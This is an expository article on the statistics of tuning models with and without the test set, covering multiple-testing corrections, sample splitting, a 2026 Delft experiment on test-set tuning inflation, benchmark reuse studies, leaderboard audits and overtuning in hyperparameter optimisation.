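*Evaluation of multiple prediction models*, a 2020 paper on medical prediction by Westphal and Brannath, proposes taking every model whose tuning score is within one standard error of the best, testing them all on the final evaluation set, and correcting for that number of tests. The standard advice is to take only one setting to the final set, which Westphal and Brannath argue wastes information. If the tuning scores are noisy, the model with the best score may be much worse than one that scored almost as well, and the better model never gets a final test.

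The correction has to count only the models that the researcher carries over, because the earlier rounds did not touch the final set. Westphal and Brannath also replace Bonferroni with a joint correction, which they call the maxT approach. It works as follows:

1. Record which final questions each candidate gets right.
2. Estimate from this record how strongly the candidates' scores are correlated.
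3. Calculate the value that the largest of the candidates' test statistics would exceed only 5% of the time if none of them were better than the benchmark.
4. Declare a candidate better if its own statistic exceeds that value.

The correction is slight when the candidates are near-copies, because the largest statistic then behaves almost like a single one, and it is nearly as strict as Bonferroni when the candidates are unrelated.

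In the example with one better setting, a joint correction for all 20 settings on all 1,000 questions lowers the critical $z$ from Bonferroni's 3.02 to about 2.91 and raises the power from 42% to 47%. Carrying several candidates into the final test helps more. With 200 tuning questions, the better setting ranks first 48% of the time but is in the top five 85% of the time. Testing all five on the other 800 questions with a joint correction detects it about 43% of the time, compared with 35% for testing only the winner. Most of this gain comes from the extra candidates, not the joint correction, since Bonferroni for five tests would give 41%.

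Westphal and Brannath tested the idea on simulated data with 50 variables. In each of 5,000 runs per scenario, they trained 100 versions of penalised logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, on 200 or 400 cases. They chose candidates by cross-validation, then tested on 100 to 800 new cases whether the candidates' accuracy beat a fixed threshold. With the one-standard-error rule, they typically tested about eight models. This raised the rate of successful evaluations by up to 10% over testing only the model that did best in cross-validation, and the final model was slightly more accurate. Testing all 100 models usually did worse than testing one.

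Westphal and Brannath's second study, *Improving Model Selection by Employing the Test Data* (2019), used four kinds of learning algorithm. In *Simulation Study*, a longer report on the study's 72,000 simulated runs, Westphal found gains of up to 20% in power and 0.5 to 1 points in accuracy. The final model was most accurate when about 10 to 15 candidates went through to evaluation on the test data. When no candidate was truly good enough, a researcher who skipped the significance test and declared success whenever the best observed accuracy was above the required level had up to a 50% chance of a false positive.

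The tuning ranking failed badly on one real data set. Westphal and Brannath used 2,126 recordings of fetal heart rates, which obstetricians had labelled as normal or not. They tuned on the earliest 1,594 recordings and tested on the latest 532. The best model in tuning had a cross-validated accuracy of 93.5%, and seven others were within one standard error of it. On the test recordings, the eight models scored between 72.9% and 79.5%, and the model that had ranked first in tuning came last. None could be shown to exceed 80%, a level that a researcher might have required. Accuracy fell partly because the recordings changed over time, which no method of choosing among models can fix, but testing all eight models instead of only the top-ranked one still raised the best test accuracy by more than six points.

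This brings back selection bias, because the researcher now picks the best of several scores on the final set, and that score is too high on average. Westphal and Brannath therefore report a corrected estimate, designed to exceed the chosen model's true accuracy no more than half the time. In the fetal heart data, the correction lowered the best score from 79.5% to 78.7%. In their simulations, it removed the upward bias and usually replaced it with a slight downward one. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) gives a lower confidence limit for the same situation, computed from the candidates' predictions and the true labels.

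The joint correction also relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for small sets. With around 100 final cases, the family-wise error rate rose to as much as 10% instead of the intended 5%. Testing only the winner also missed the 5% target, though by less. Westphal and Brannath suggest an exact test for sets this small. Westphal's one-page summary of the work, *Model Selection and Evaluation in Supervised Machine Learning*, advises using test data for selection unless a study's main goal is an unbiased estimate of accuracy, in which case it should still test a single model.

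A researcher who wants a list of acceptable settings, not just one winner, can avoid the correction by using fixed-sequence testing, which *Ensuring Reliability via Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2025) describes. The researcher ranks the settings on one part of the data, then tests them in that order on the other part, each at the full 0.05 threshold, and stops at the first failure. The family-wise error rate stays at 5% because a false positive can occur only if the first bad setting in the sequence passes its test. The method is useful when several settings are good. It has no advantage in the example with one better setting, because a worse setting at the head of the list will usually end the sequence.

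### Splitting a sample in classical statistics

Statisticians studied the same trade-off long before anyone tuned a language model. In 1975 David Cox considered $m$ groups of measurements, of which just one has an average above zero. The statistician picks the group with the highest average on a share $p$ of the data and tests only that group on the rest. Vovk (2020), in *A note on data splitting with e-values*, restates Cox's formula for the probability of picking the right group and finding it significant:

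$$\Phi\left(-z+\Delta\sqrt{1-p}\right)\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Phi(v)^{m-1}\,\varphi\!\left(v-\Delta\sqrt{p}\right)dv$$

The first factor is the power of the final test and the integral is the chance of selecting the right group, so the table of splits uses the same calculation, except that Cox's groups are independent, which gives $\sqrt{p}$ where the example has $\sqrt{2p}$.

Cox compared splitting the data with a joint test that uses all of it and allows for the selection. With ten groups, a one-sided threshold of 0.01 and $\Delta=4$, splitting succeeded 54%, 64% and 53% of the time when the selection used 20%, 40% and 60% of the data. The joint test succeeded 82% of the time, and it also did better than splitting in every other case Cox tabulated. Cox still thought well of splitting, which had an efficiency of about 80% and let the statistician choose a test after looking at part of the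 data.

His main objection was that two people who analyse the same data by the same method can get different answers because they split the data differently. Vovk split each of several simulated data sets at random 100 times. When the power was neither very high nor very low, the same data were often significant under one split and not under another. To solve this, Vovk replaces p-values with e-values, which measure evidence like the payoff of a bet against the null hypothesis. An average of e-values is also a valid e-value, so the researcher can average over many splits. More simply, someone with a benchmark can fix one split before tuning and publish it, which at least prevents them from choosing a favourable split afterwards.

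More recent work concerns observational studies, in which researchers compare people who did and did not receive a treatment, without assigning it themselves. Yin and Small's example is children exposed to second-hand smoke, with many possible health effects to test. In such studies, splitting the data can give more power than the Bonferroni correction. In one simulation in *Planning for gold* (2024), picking a single outcome on 20% of the data gave a power of 0.24, while Bonferroni on all the data gave 0.16. According to *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024), Bonferroni was better in randomised trials.

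The difference comes from hidden bias. Tests in observational studies must allow for unseen differences between the groups, which leaves many hypotheses with almost no chance of being confirmed. Bonferroni still counts these hypotheses in its correction, while a planning sample lets researchers drop them before the final test. Comparing two models on the same questions is closer to a randomised trial, because neither model gets an easier set. The advantage of splitting in observational studies is therefore weak evidence for splitting a benchmark. For large numbers of hypotheses, *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) likewise found that splitting and then applying Bonferroni did not lower the smallest effect that the procedure could detect.

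*Protocols for Observational Studies* also describes cross-screening, which recovers some of the data lost to splitting. The researcher tunes on one half and tests on the other, then swaps the halves, and corrects for two tests. In the example with one better setting, this succeeds about 50% of the time, compared with 42% for an ordinary 500/500 split and 47% for the joint correction. The researcher must tune twice, without letting the first round's results influence the second, and the two rounds may select different settings.

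### When a separate tuning subset is the better choice

With 20 settings, splitting has no clear advantage over a good correction. With 200 settings, only one of which is better than the baseline, Bonferroni on all 1,000 questions has 20% power. A 500/500 split picks the better setting 53% of the time and has 28% power overall. The joint correction has about 27% power, but the researcher must have saved every setting's answers to every question.

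The case for splitting is stronger when nobody knows the number of rounds. Suppose the researcher corrects for 20 rounds but actually ran 200. If the tests are independent and no setting differs from the baseline, the family-wise error rate is $1-0.9975^{200}$, or 39%, instead of 5%. With a clean split, a miscount doesn't affect the final test.

Adaptive tuning is the hardest case to correct for, because a safe correction must also cover every setting the researcher would have tried if the scores had been different. If the researcher learns only whether the score improved in each of 20 rounds, there are 1,048,575 possible settings, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would leave less than 1% power to detect the 4-point gain. This is the worst case, but you cannot tell from a list of the 20 settings how much milder the true inflation is. The final test on 800 untouched questions keeps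 its 5% limit on false positives, and it still has 72% power if the tuning has found a setting that is 4 points better.

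## The Delft experiment of 2026: 36,000 models tuned with and without the test set

In the worked example, the damage from tuning on the evaluation questions depended on an assumed rate of disagreement between the settings. In October 2026 Fregonara and colleagues, three researchers at Delft University of Technology, measured the damage on real models. Textbooks treat tuning on the test set as a serious offence, yet several well-known developers appear to have done it, and nobody had measured the effect before when every model in a comparison is tuned this way.

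Their list of examples also includes BERT, a language model from Google. Its developers searched exhaustively for good settings on the GLUE language tasks and kept the model that scored best on the development questions. On the smaller tasks they also trained several times from different random starting points and kept the best result. Choosing models this way inflates scores on the development questions, but not scores that GLUE's server computes on the hidden test labels.

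### The paired design

The experiment compared eight network architectures on each of five benchmarks. MNIST-1D is a small artificial data set in which a network recognises digits drawn as one-dimensional signals, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The other three are language tasks from GLUE, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). For the language tasks, the researchers took pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa and trained them further on each task.

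For each architecture, one run went as follows:

1. Pool all the labelled examples and draw a training set from the pool at random, putting each example back after drawing it, until the training set is as large as the pool. Some examples come up more than once, and about 37% never do.
2. Divide the examples that never came up into two equal halves, a tuning subset and a test set.
3. Draw 30 settings at random. Each is a combination of learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large internal numbers), the random seed that fixes the network's starting point, and one or two other choices.
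4. Train a model with each setting and score all 30 models on both halves.
5. Pick the model with the highest score on the tuning subset and, separately, the model with the highest score on the test set.

The researchers repeated this 30 times per architecture with a new random division of the data each time. That makes $8\times30\times30$, or 7,200 models per benchmark and 36,000 in total. Their measure of inflation is the difference between the two winners' scores on the test set:

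$$\Delta = A(\lambda_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{test}}) - A(\lambda_{\text{tune}}, D_{\text{test}})$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $D_{\text{test}}$ is the test set, and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{tune}}$ are the settings that scored highest on the test set and on the tuning subset. The difference can't be negative, because $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ has the highest test score of all 30 settings. Both settings were chosen from the same 30 trained models, so differences in training can't explain the gap.

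On average, $\Delta$ equals the selection bias. The two halves are the same size and come from the same source, so the models selected on them have the same true accuracy on average. The test score of the model chosen on the tuning subset is unbiased, so the average amount by which the other model outscores it is due to luck.

The researchers checked this on CIFAR-10 using an independent set of 2,000 new images. Models chosen on the tuning subset averaged 86.16% on these images, and those chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%. Tuning on the test set had raised the test scores without producing better models.

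### The size of the inflation

All 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark showed inflation. Choosing among three settings was enough to make it detectable on MNIST-1D and the language tasks, while CIFAR-10 needed about 15. The table gives the gains in percentage points. Its last column shows what the selection bias formula predicts for 30 equally good settings that make unrelated mistakes.

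| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Average gain | Range over eight architectures | Predicted for 30 unrelated settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.5 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20–0.85 | 1.8 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72–1.56 | 3.7 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99–1.58 | 2.7 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26–2.81 | 4.2 |

DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had the largest gain, from 59.06% to 61.87% on RTE. Gains were largest on the smallest test sets, as the formula predicts.

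Fregonara and colleagues call these gains mild because they are comparable to ordinary noise. In 35 of the 40 cases, the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation, across the 30 runs, of the scores from tuning without the test set. The five exceptions were DistilBERT on RTE and four architectures on MRPC.

This comparison makes the inflation look more harmless than it is, because averaging over repeated runs reduces noise but not bias. When RoBERTa was tuned without the test set, its scores on RTE had a standard deviation of 1.88 points, so the average of 30 runs is uncertain by only about 0.34 points. The 1.26-point gain from test-set tuning does not shrink with more runs. Much of the run-to-run noise also comes from the choice of test examples, and a paired comparison cancels part of it.

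### Why thirty rounds did so little damage

Choosing the best of 30 settings inflated the scores about as much as choosing the best of two to four independent, equally good models would have. The observed gains were only a quarter to a half of what would be predicted for unrelated settings. Treating the 30 rounds as independent tests would therefore greatly overstate the problem. If each test had a 2.5% chance of a false win, the chance of at least one would be 53%.

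Much of the explanation is that tuned versions of one model give similar answers, so chance in the choice of test examples mostly raises or lowers their scores together. Mania et al. compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and found that, on average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. For models of the same accuracy with independent mistakes, the figure would be 62%. All 66 were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

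Variants of a single design agree even more often. Mania et al. ran an automatic search over network designs on CIFAR-10 and picked 20 of the designs at random. Their average accuracy was 96.8%. If their mistakes were independent, two models would agree on about 94% of images, but they actually agreed on 97.5%.

They then proved that similarity between models increases the number a researcher can safely score on one test set. For 50,000 images and models about 76% accurate, a Bonferroni-style calculation shows that, with 95% probability, 257,397 models fixed in advance will all score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Accounting for the 85% similarity multiplies this number by four. For the 20 similar CIFAR-10 designs, the factor was about ten.

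If the CIFAR-10 models in the Delft experiment were as alike as the ones from that search, two of them would disagree on 2.5% of images. The worked example's formula for similar settings would then give an expected bias of about 0.2 points, compared with 0.5 for unrelated settings. The observed bias was lower still, at 0.12 points, because the 30 settings were not equally good. A poor learning rate does badly on any set of examples, so fewer than 30 settings had a real chance of winning. The gain was exactly zero in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, nearly always because the same setting won on both halves, but in only 13% of the MRPC runs, where the gains were larger.

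Another reason is that choosing a setting transfers little information from the test set into the model. Picking one of 30 settings transfers at most $\log_2 30$, or about five bits. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do machine-learning research, describes a 2021 proposal by Arora and Zhang to estimate overfitting by how much information it would take to describe the model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. A learning rate and a few other numbers make a short description.

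Training on the test examples inflates scores much more than selecting settings on them, because the network can memorize the labels. When the Delft researchers deliberately trained on the test set, their best models scored between 98.9% and 100%. Selecting settings on the test set closed at most 9.6% of the gap between the scores of models tuned without it and those near-perfect scores.

A Bonferroni correction for 30 rounds would therefore have been far too strict in this experiment. It is hard to take advantage of this, however, because the researchers knew how small the inflation was only after also scoring every model on a separate tuning subset. A joint correction, which estimates the overlap from each model's saved answers, is safer than guessing an effective number of rounds.

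### Earlier evidence from heavily reused test sets

The Delft result agrees with two studies from 2019 that looked for the effects of years of test-set reuse. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which researchers had used for almost a decade. They took new images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. Then they ran published models on 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images. The Delft group later used the same CIFAR-10 images as a check.

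Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. With test sets of this size, chance accounts for only about one point either way. So either years of tuning had inflated the old scores, or the new images were harder.

Later models lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did. Each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If tuning had caused the losses, later models should have lost more, because their developers had more old scores to learn from.

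Recht and colleagues also showed that small changes in how correctly labelled images were selected could produce drops of this size. The paid workers who labelled the ImageNet photographs sometimes disagreed about whether a photograph showed a given object. Models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test set when a new set used the photographs that workers chose most often, and about 12 points lower when a new set matched the original's rate of agreement.

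Tuning could still have inflated all models' scores by the same amount, because that would leave the ranking and the trend unchanged. Recht and colleagues noted that ruling this out would require a test set drawn at random from the same source as the old one. The Delft design provides this by dividing one pool at random, and it did find a nearly uniform upward shift, but on CIFAR-10 the shift was only about 0.1 points. The Delft models tuned without the test set still fell from an average of 93.9% on their own test images to 86.2% on the new ones, so most of the drop must come from the images. Thirty rounds of tuning can't reproduce ten years of tuning by a whole field, but a hidden bias of several points now looks unlikely.

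*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* studied 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, and also had random splits. Contestants submitted predictions for all the test examples without knowing which ones counted towards the public ranking. Among the competitions scored by accuracy, the busiest had 35,247 submissions and about 250,000 public test examples, and its public and final scores were almost identical. In the four busiest accuracy competitions, the public and final scores of the top tenth of submissions differed by at most about one percentage point.

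The researchers did find some signs of tuning. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Improbably large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the best submissions. With this many test examples, though, even a gap too small to matter can be statistically significant.

Five competitions scored by accuracy had large average gaps, but one had not split its data randomly and the others had very little data, such as a public test set of 90 examples or recordings from only seven people. The study suggested 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against this kind of overfitting. The Delft results fit that advice, with a gain of 0.12 points on 11,040 examples and 1.80 on 509. We can therefore infer little from the reassuring Kaggle and ImageNet results about the many language-model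 benchmarks with a few hundred questions.

### Rankings when one side tunes on the test set

The Delft group also studied rankings, because most readers of a benchmark want to know which model is better. They averaged each architecture's score over the 30 runs and ranked the eight architectures on each benchmark. Then they tuned one architecture at a time on the test set, while the other seven kept their scores from tuning without it. Of the 40 architectures, 18 moved up at least one place.

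On RTE, for example, BERT scored 67.85% without test-set tuning and ranked fifth. With test-set tuning it scored 69.60%, ahead of ALBERT at 68.35% and XLNet at 68.53%. When ALBERT and XLNet were also tuned on the test set, they rose to 70.03% and 70.45%, and BERT was fifth again.

When all eight architectures were tuned on the test set, only two of the 40 models (eight on each of five benchmarks) overtook a rival, one on MRPC and one on CoLA. Each was within 0.3 points of the model it overtook, a gap much smaller than the run-to-run noise. The top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. As the authors acknowledge, CIFAR-10 adds little to this finding, because its eight models were so far apart that even one-sided tuning let only one of them overtake another.

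These rankings average 30 runs, while a typical paper has one test set. In single runs, tuning everything on the test set changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 possible pairs, depending on the benchmark. Two runs tuned without the test set but with different random splits differed more, by 2.5 to 7.2 pairs.

In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) tried one-sided tuning on real leaderboards. The Therapeutics Data Commons, an open collection of drug-research data, ranks models on 22 tasks, such as predicting whether a compound is toxic or how quickly the body clears it. Its test sets are public, including the labels. The researchers, several of whom work for the drug-discovery company Receptor.AI, built their own models from decision trees and tuned them twice, first properly, by cross-validation on the training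 data, and then deliberately on the test data. Each time, they chose the descriptions of the molecules and then the settings.

The models tuned without the test set reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards, while those deliberately tuned on it did so on 10 and came first on five. Test-set tuning raised the rank from 14th to first on a task about clearance by liver enzymes, and from 16th to second on liver injury. On a few tasks the rank barely changed, and on one it stayed 21st.

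The real difference between tuning with and without the test set may be somewhat larger than reported. For each task, Koleiev and colleagues built an untuned model, one with selected molecular descriptions, and one with tuned settings as well, and counted whichever ranked highest on the leaderboard. Even the ranks for tuning without the test set therefore come from picking the best of three models on the test set.

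Koleiev and colleagues also found two published entries with the same fault, apparently by accident. Before tuning, the code for both entries randomly split the full data set again, so some test molecules ended up among the tuning examples. After they corrected the split, one entry fell from first place to third and the other from second to eighth. Still, test-set tuning does not seem to explain the whole ranking. MapLight, a model that uses the same molecular descriptions for every task, ranked in the top three on 17 leaderboards, more than the models deliberately tuned on the test set did.

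### The case for open test-set tuning

Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers who tune on the test set should say so, and that comparisons among models tuned this way can still be meaningful, though they do not recommend the practice. They are partly concerned with fairness to newcomers. If the published scores on a benchmark come from test-set tuning, a new method tuned without the test set starts a point or two behind and may never be published. Its developers could instead tune on the test set too and disclose it.

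Tuning openly on the test set also lets all the examples go into the final comparison, a statistical advantage that the paper doesn't count. On RTE, each run had 509 examples for tuning and 509 for testing. If two models disagree on 20% of the examples, a test on 509 of them can detect a gap of about 5.6 points with 80% power, while a test on all 1,018 could detect a gap of about 3.9 points. The larger test set would be worth having if the two models' selection biases really cancelled.

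The experiment can't show that the gains from tuning on the test set cancel well enough for a significance test. A stable ranking means that the better model usually stays ahead, but a valid p-value requires that two equally good models rarely appear to differ. Fregonara and colleagues did not test differences between architectures for significance, and the gains were not equal. On RTE, RoBERTa gained 1.26 points and DistilBERT 2.81. Tuning would put two equally accurate models with these gains 1.5 points apart on average.

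Tuning on the test set does more harm when only one side does it. Suppose two models are equally accurate on a task like RTE, and only one has the average gain of 1.8 points. With 20% disagreement, the standard error of the difference between them is 2.0 points, so the bias moves the expected result almost one standard error towards significance. The chance of a false win rises from 2.5% to more than 10%. Researchers rarely tune both sides equally, because they usually work harder on their own method than on the baseline. Disclosure would have to cover how many rounds of tuning each side had, and it doesn't help when developers don't know that test examples reached their tuning data, as seems to have happened with the two drug-property entries.

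The small gains also depend on the tuning method. The 30 settings were drawn at random, so no score influenced the next setting. Fregonara and colleagues chose random search because it is the practice they had evidence of, and they acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier scores, including tuning by hand, could overfit more. The gain was still small in their one larger trial, with 100 settings and 10,000 test examples, but that trial also used random search and covered only one architecture on the artificial digits. The experiment did not test AI agents that tune adaptively for hundreds of rounds.

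*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution about reusing public language-model benchmarks. A common explanation for the good record of reused test sets is that researchers mostly react to clear improvements over the previous best score, which limits what they learn about the test examples. The test set size needed for reliable results then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Many language-model benchmarks, however, combine several tasks, and developers see a score for each. The paper proves that the protection weakens rapidly as the number of separate scores increases. When the number of scores reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of submissions, the required test set size can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Simple attacks in the paper on snapshots of four language-model benchmarks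 also made some models rank first on the test set but not on held-out data.

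## The 2025 reanalysis of tuning runs: when the tuning subset misleads

In the Delft experiment, models chosen on a separate tuning subset were no better on new images than models chosen on the test set. A tuning subset keeps the final test valid whichever setting the researcher picks, but it does not guarantee a good choice. Because the subset is also a limited set of examples, someone who tries enough settings on it may replace a good setting with one that scored higher by luck.

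Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning. They reanalyzed the published records of seven large tuning studies to measure how often it happens and how severe it is.

### Overtuning and the gap between tuning and test scores

At any point in a tuning run, the researcher's current choice is the setting with the lowest tuning error so far. Call it $\lambda^*_t$ after $t$ rounds. Overtuning is the amount by which its true error exceeds that of the best choice the researcher has held so far:

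$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})$$

An invented run of five rounds shows how this works. In practice, the researcher would estimate the true error from separate test data that they do not see while tuning.

| Round | Tuning error | True error | Lowest tuning error so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 32% | Yes |
| 2 | 26% | 28% | Yes |
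| 3 | 27% | 25% | No |
| 4 | 24% | 27% | Yes |
| 5 | 22% | 29% | Yes |

The researcher ends with the fifth setting, which has a true error of 29%. Stopping one round earlier would have given 27%, so the overtuning is 2 points. The third setting was better than both, but it never had the lowest tuning error, so it does not count towards overtuning. The loss against the best setting tried, 4 points here, is called test regret.

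The final choice's tuning error is 7 points lower than its true error. Schneider and colleagues call this gap meta-overfitting, and it can be large without causing overtuning. If every tuning error in the table were exactly 7 points too low, the settings would still be in the right order. Overtuning happens only when the gap differs between settings by enough to reverse their order.

To compare overtuning across tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement that any of the researcher's choices achieved over the first setting. In the invented run, that improvement was $32-27=5$ points, so the relative overtuning is $2/5$, or 0.4. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the first setting tried.

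Low overtuning doesn't show that tuning went well, because someone who tries only one setting can't overtune. Schneider and colleagues compare a researcher who tries a single setting, with a true error of 35%, to another who tries ten, reaches a setting with a true error of 20%, and ends with one at 22%. The second researcher has overtuned but still has a much better model.

### How often it happened

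The seven studies covered linear models, decision-tree methods and neural networks, mostly on tabular data. Each had recorded a tuning score and a test score for every setting. The runs ranged from about 30 settings to a grid of 62,208. Settings were either drawn at random or taken from a fixed grid, so earlier scores did not influence later settings.

About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in 70% of the runs and above 1 in about 10%. In those last runs, the researcher would have done better to keep the first setting.

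These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which no choice improved on the first setting's test score by at least 0.001 (0.1 points of accuracy), because dividing by an improvement close to zero gives meaningless values. The 10% of remaining runs that ended below their starting point are only about 6% of all runs, but some of the excluded runs may also have ended lower than they started. If the first setting was the best and every later choice was worse, the improvement is zero and the run is excluded, even though tuning only lowered the score. The share of all runs that ended below their starting point could therefore be well above 10%.

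The amount of overtuning also differed greatly between studies. The study with the huge grid, which tuned small neural networks on four regression tasks, had almost none. Two others had overtuning in more than half of their runs, and severe overtuning in more than 15%. The overall figures depend on how many runs each study contributed, so they are a poor guide to any particular project.

### Data size, metrics and algorithms

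One of the seven studies, by Nagler and colleagues (2024), varied several factors systematically, so their effects can be separated. It included 14,400 random-search runs of 500 settings each on ten yes-or-no prediction tasks. Schneider and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the odds that a run overtuned and another to the relative size of the overtuning where it occurred. The table converts the models' coefficients into multipliers. The reference case is elastic net, a penalised linear model, tuned for accuracy on 500 examples with a single split into training and tuning data.

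| Change from the reference case | Odds of overtuning | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five random splits | × 0.77 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
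| Small neural network | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost | × 5.0 | × 15 |

Log loss scores a model's probabilities, and ROC AUC measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Overtuning is more frequent with these metrics than with accuracy, but it is smaller. Log loss was also less prone to overtuning than accuracy in several of the other studies. A likely reason is that accuracy counts only right and wrong answers, so a few borderline examples can change which setting scores best.

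XGBoost and CatBoost build long sequences of decision trees. Relative overtuning is also high when tuning has little to gain, so CatBoost's factor of 15 does not by itself show serious harm. In absolute terms the neural network did worst. For accuracy on 500 examples with a single split, the fitted model's estimates of test regret are 1.1 points for elastic net, 1.8 for CatBoost and 2.3 for the neural network. Two of the other studies found tree-based methods fairly robust and neural networks more vulnerable, so the ranking of algorithms differs between studies.

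More rounds raised the odds of overtuning, but the increase levelled off well before round 500. Schneider and colleagues describe the whole analysis as exploratory and warn that, with this much data, even negligible effects are statistically significant. The effect sizes are therefore more informative than the p-values.

### Cawley and Talbot's earlier experiments

Cawley and Talbot had already shown this problem in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010), using artificial data for which they could calculate the true error. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 examples and tuned a classifier on each, adjusting its settings step by step to lower the error in four-fold cross-validation. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling for all 100 steps, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 and then slowly rose as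 the tuning began to fit the peculiarities of the 64 examples.

They also compared two versions of the same classifier on 13 standard data sets. Both classify a new case by its similarity to known cases. The simple version has one setting for how quickly similarity fades with distance, and the flexible version has one for every input variable. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. In practice, it had the better tuning score on 11 of the 13 data sets but the higher test error on 10. On a heart disease data set with 170 training examples and 13 variables, its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

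From this, Cawley and Talbot argued that a tuning score need not be right on average, because a score that is wrong by the same amount for every setting still identifies the best one. Low random noise matters more, and the more settings there are to adjust, the more likely noise is to lead to a poor choice.

### Tuning programs that learn from earlier scores

Random search ignores earlier scores, but many tuning programs use Bayesian optimisation, a form of adaptive tuning. After each round, the program updates a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried settings, then tries the most promising setting. The Delft experiment did not cover adaptive tuning.

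Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared the two methods on 64 data sets, with 100 repetitions of 250 rounds for each method. They wanted to separate two sources of the gap between tuning and test scores. The first is selection bias, which occurs under any search method. The second is that an adaptive program may widen the gap further by concentrating on settings similar to those that scored well by chance, which benefit from the same chance effects.

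To isolate the second source, they averaged the gap over all the settings proposed in each round, including those that did not win. With random search this average should stay near zero, because a setting drawn in round 250 is no more likely to score well by chance than one drawn in round 1. With Bayesian optimisation the average gap rose significantly over the rounds on 25 of 29 two-class data sets, 16 of 19 data sets with more classes and 3 of 16 regression tasks, after a Bonferroni correction within each group. On one data set of 48,842 examples, the settings proposed in the last rounds scored about 0.8 points higher on the 500 tuning examples than on the test data.

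The gap for the setting that Bayesian optimisation finally chose averaged 3.3 points with two classes and 2.9 with more. As tuning data increased, the gap shrank faster for random search than for Bayesian optimisation. On the data set just mentioned, the gap for Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times the gap for random search with 100 tuning examples and 3.3 times with 5,000.

Even so, Bayesian optimisation found settings that did better on the test data. Schneider and colleagues found a compatible result when they ran two Bayesian programs, HEBO and SMAC3, for 250 rounds. Compared with random search, the odds of overtuning were 9% higher with HEBO and 21% higher with SMAC3, but the relative size of the overtuning was about a quarter smaller. HEBO had slightly lower test regret than random search, and SMAC3 had about the same.

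The evidence on language models is thinner. In a bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) tuned the training of four small models for 30 rounds at a time. Average overtuning was about 0.04 points on a task with 8,980 tuning examples and 0.28 points on one with 1,257. Overtuning was larger with Bayesian optimisation than with random search, contrary to the result of Schneider and colleagues. The differences were small, and Agbaria acknowledges that the data did not meet the assumptions of the thesis's statistical tests.

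### Ways to tune better

The most reliable remedy is a less noisy tuning score. Cross-validation inside the tuning data, the inner loop of nested cross-validation, reduced both the frequency and the size of overtuning. On the data set of 48,842 examples, using ten folds instead of a single split cut the gap for Bayesian optimisation's final choice from 2.2 to 1.3 points. Cross-validation takes more computation, since the five-fold version trains five models per setting and the repeated version in the table trains 25. Schneider and colleagues suggest doing less of this computation for settings that look poor after the first few folds. Cross-validation does not help someone who changes only the prompt of a finished language model, because there is no training to repeat and every tuning example can already be used to score the prompt in every round.

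Reshuffling means drawing a new random split into training and tuning data for each setting. With a fixed split, an unrepresentative tuning subset can favour the same kind of setting in every round. In a 2018 doctoral thesis, Lévesque tested reshuffling on 118 data sets with support vector machines and found that it improved results on new data, especially when each setting was evaluated on only one split. Nagler and colleagues later found the same for random search.

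Schneider and colleagues found that the benefit of reshuffling depends on the circumstances. Across all the random-search runs, reshuffling made overtuning very slightly more common. With a single split and ROC AUC as the metric, it reduced the odds of overtuning by 23% and the test regret by about 0.006. In those runs the gap between tuning and test scores grew by 0.055, so a researcher who judged reshuffling by that gap would have rejected it.

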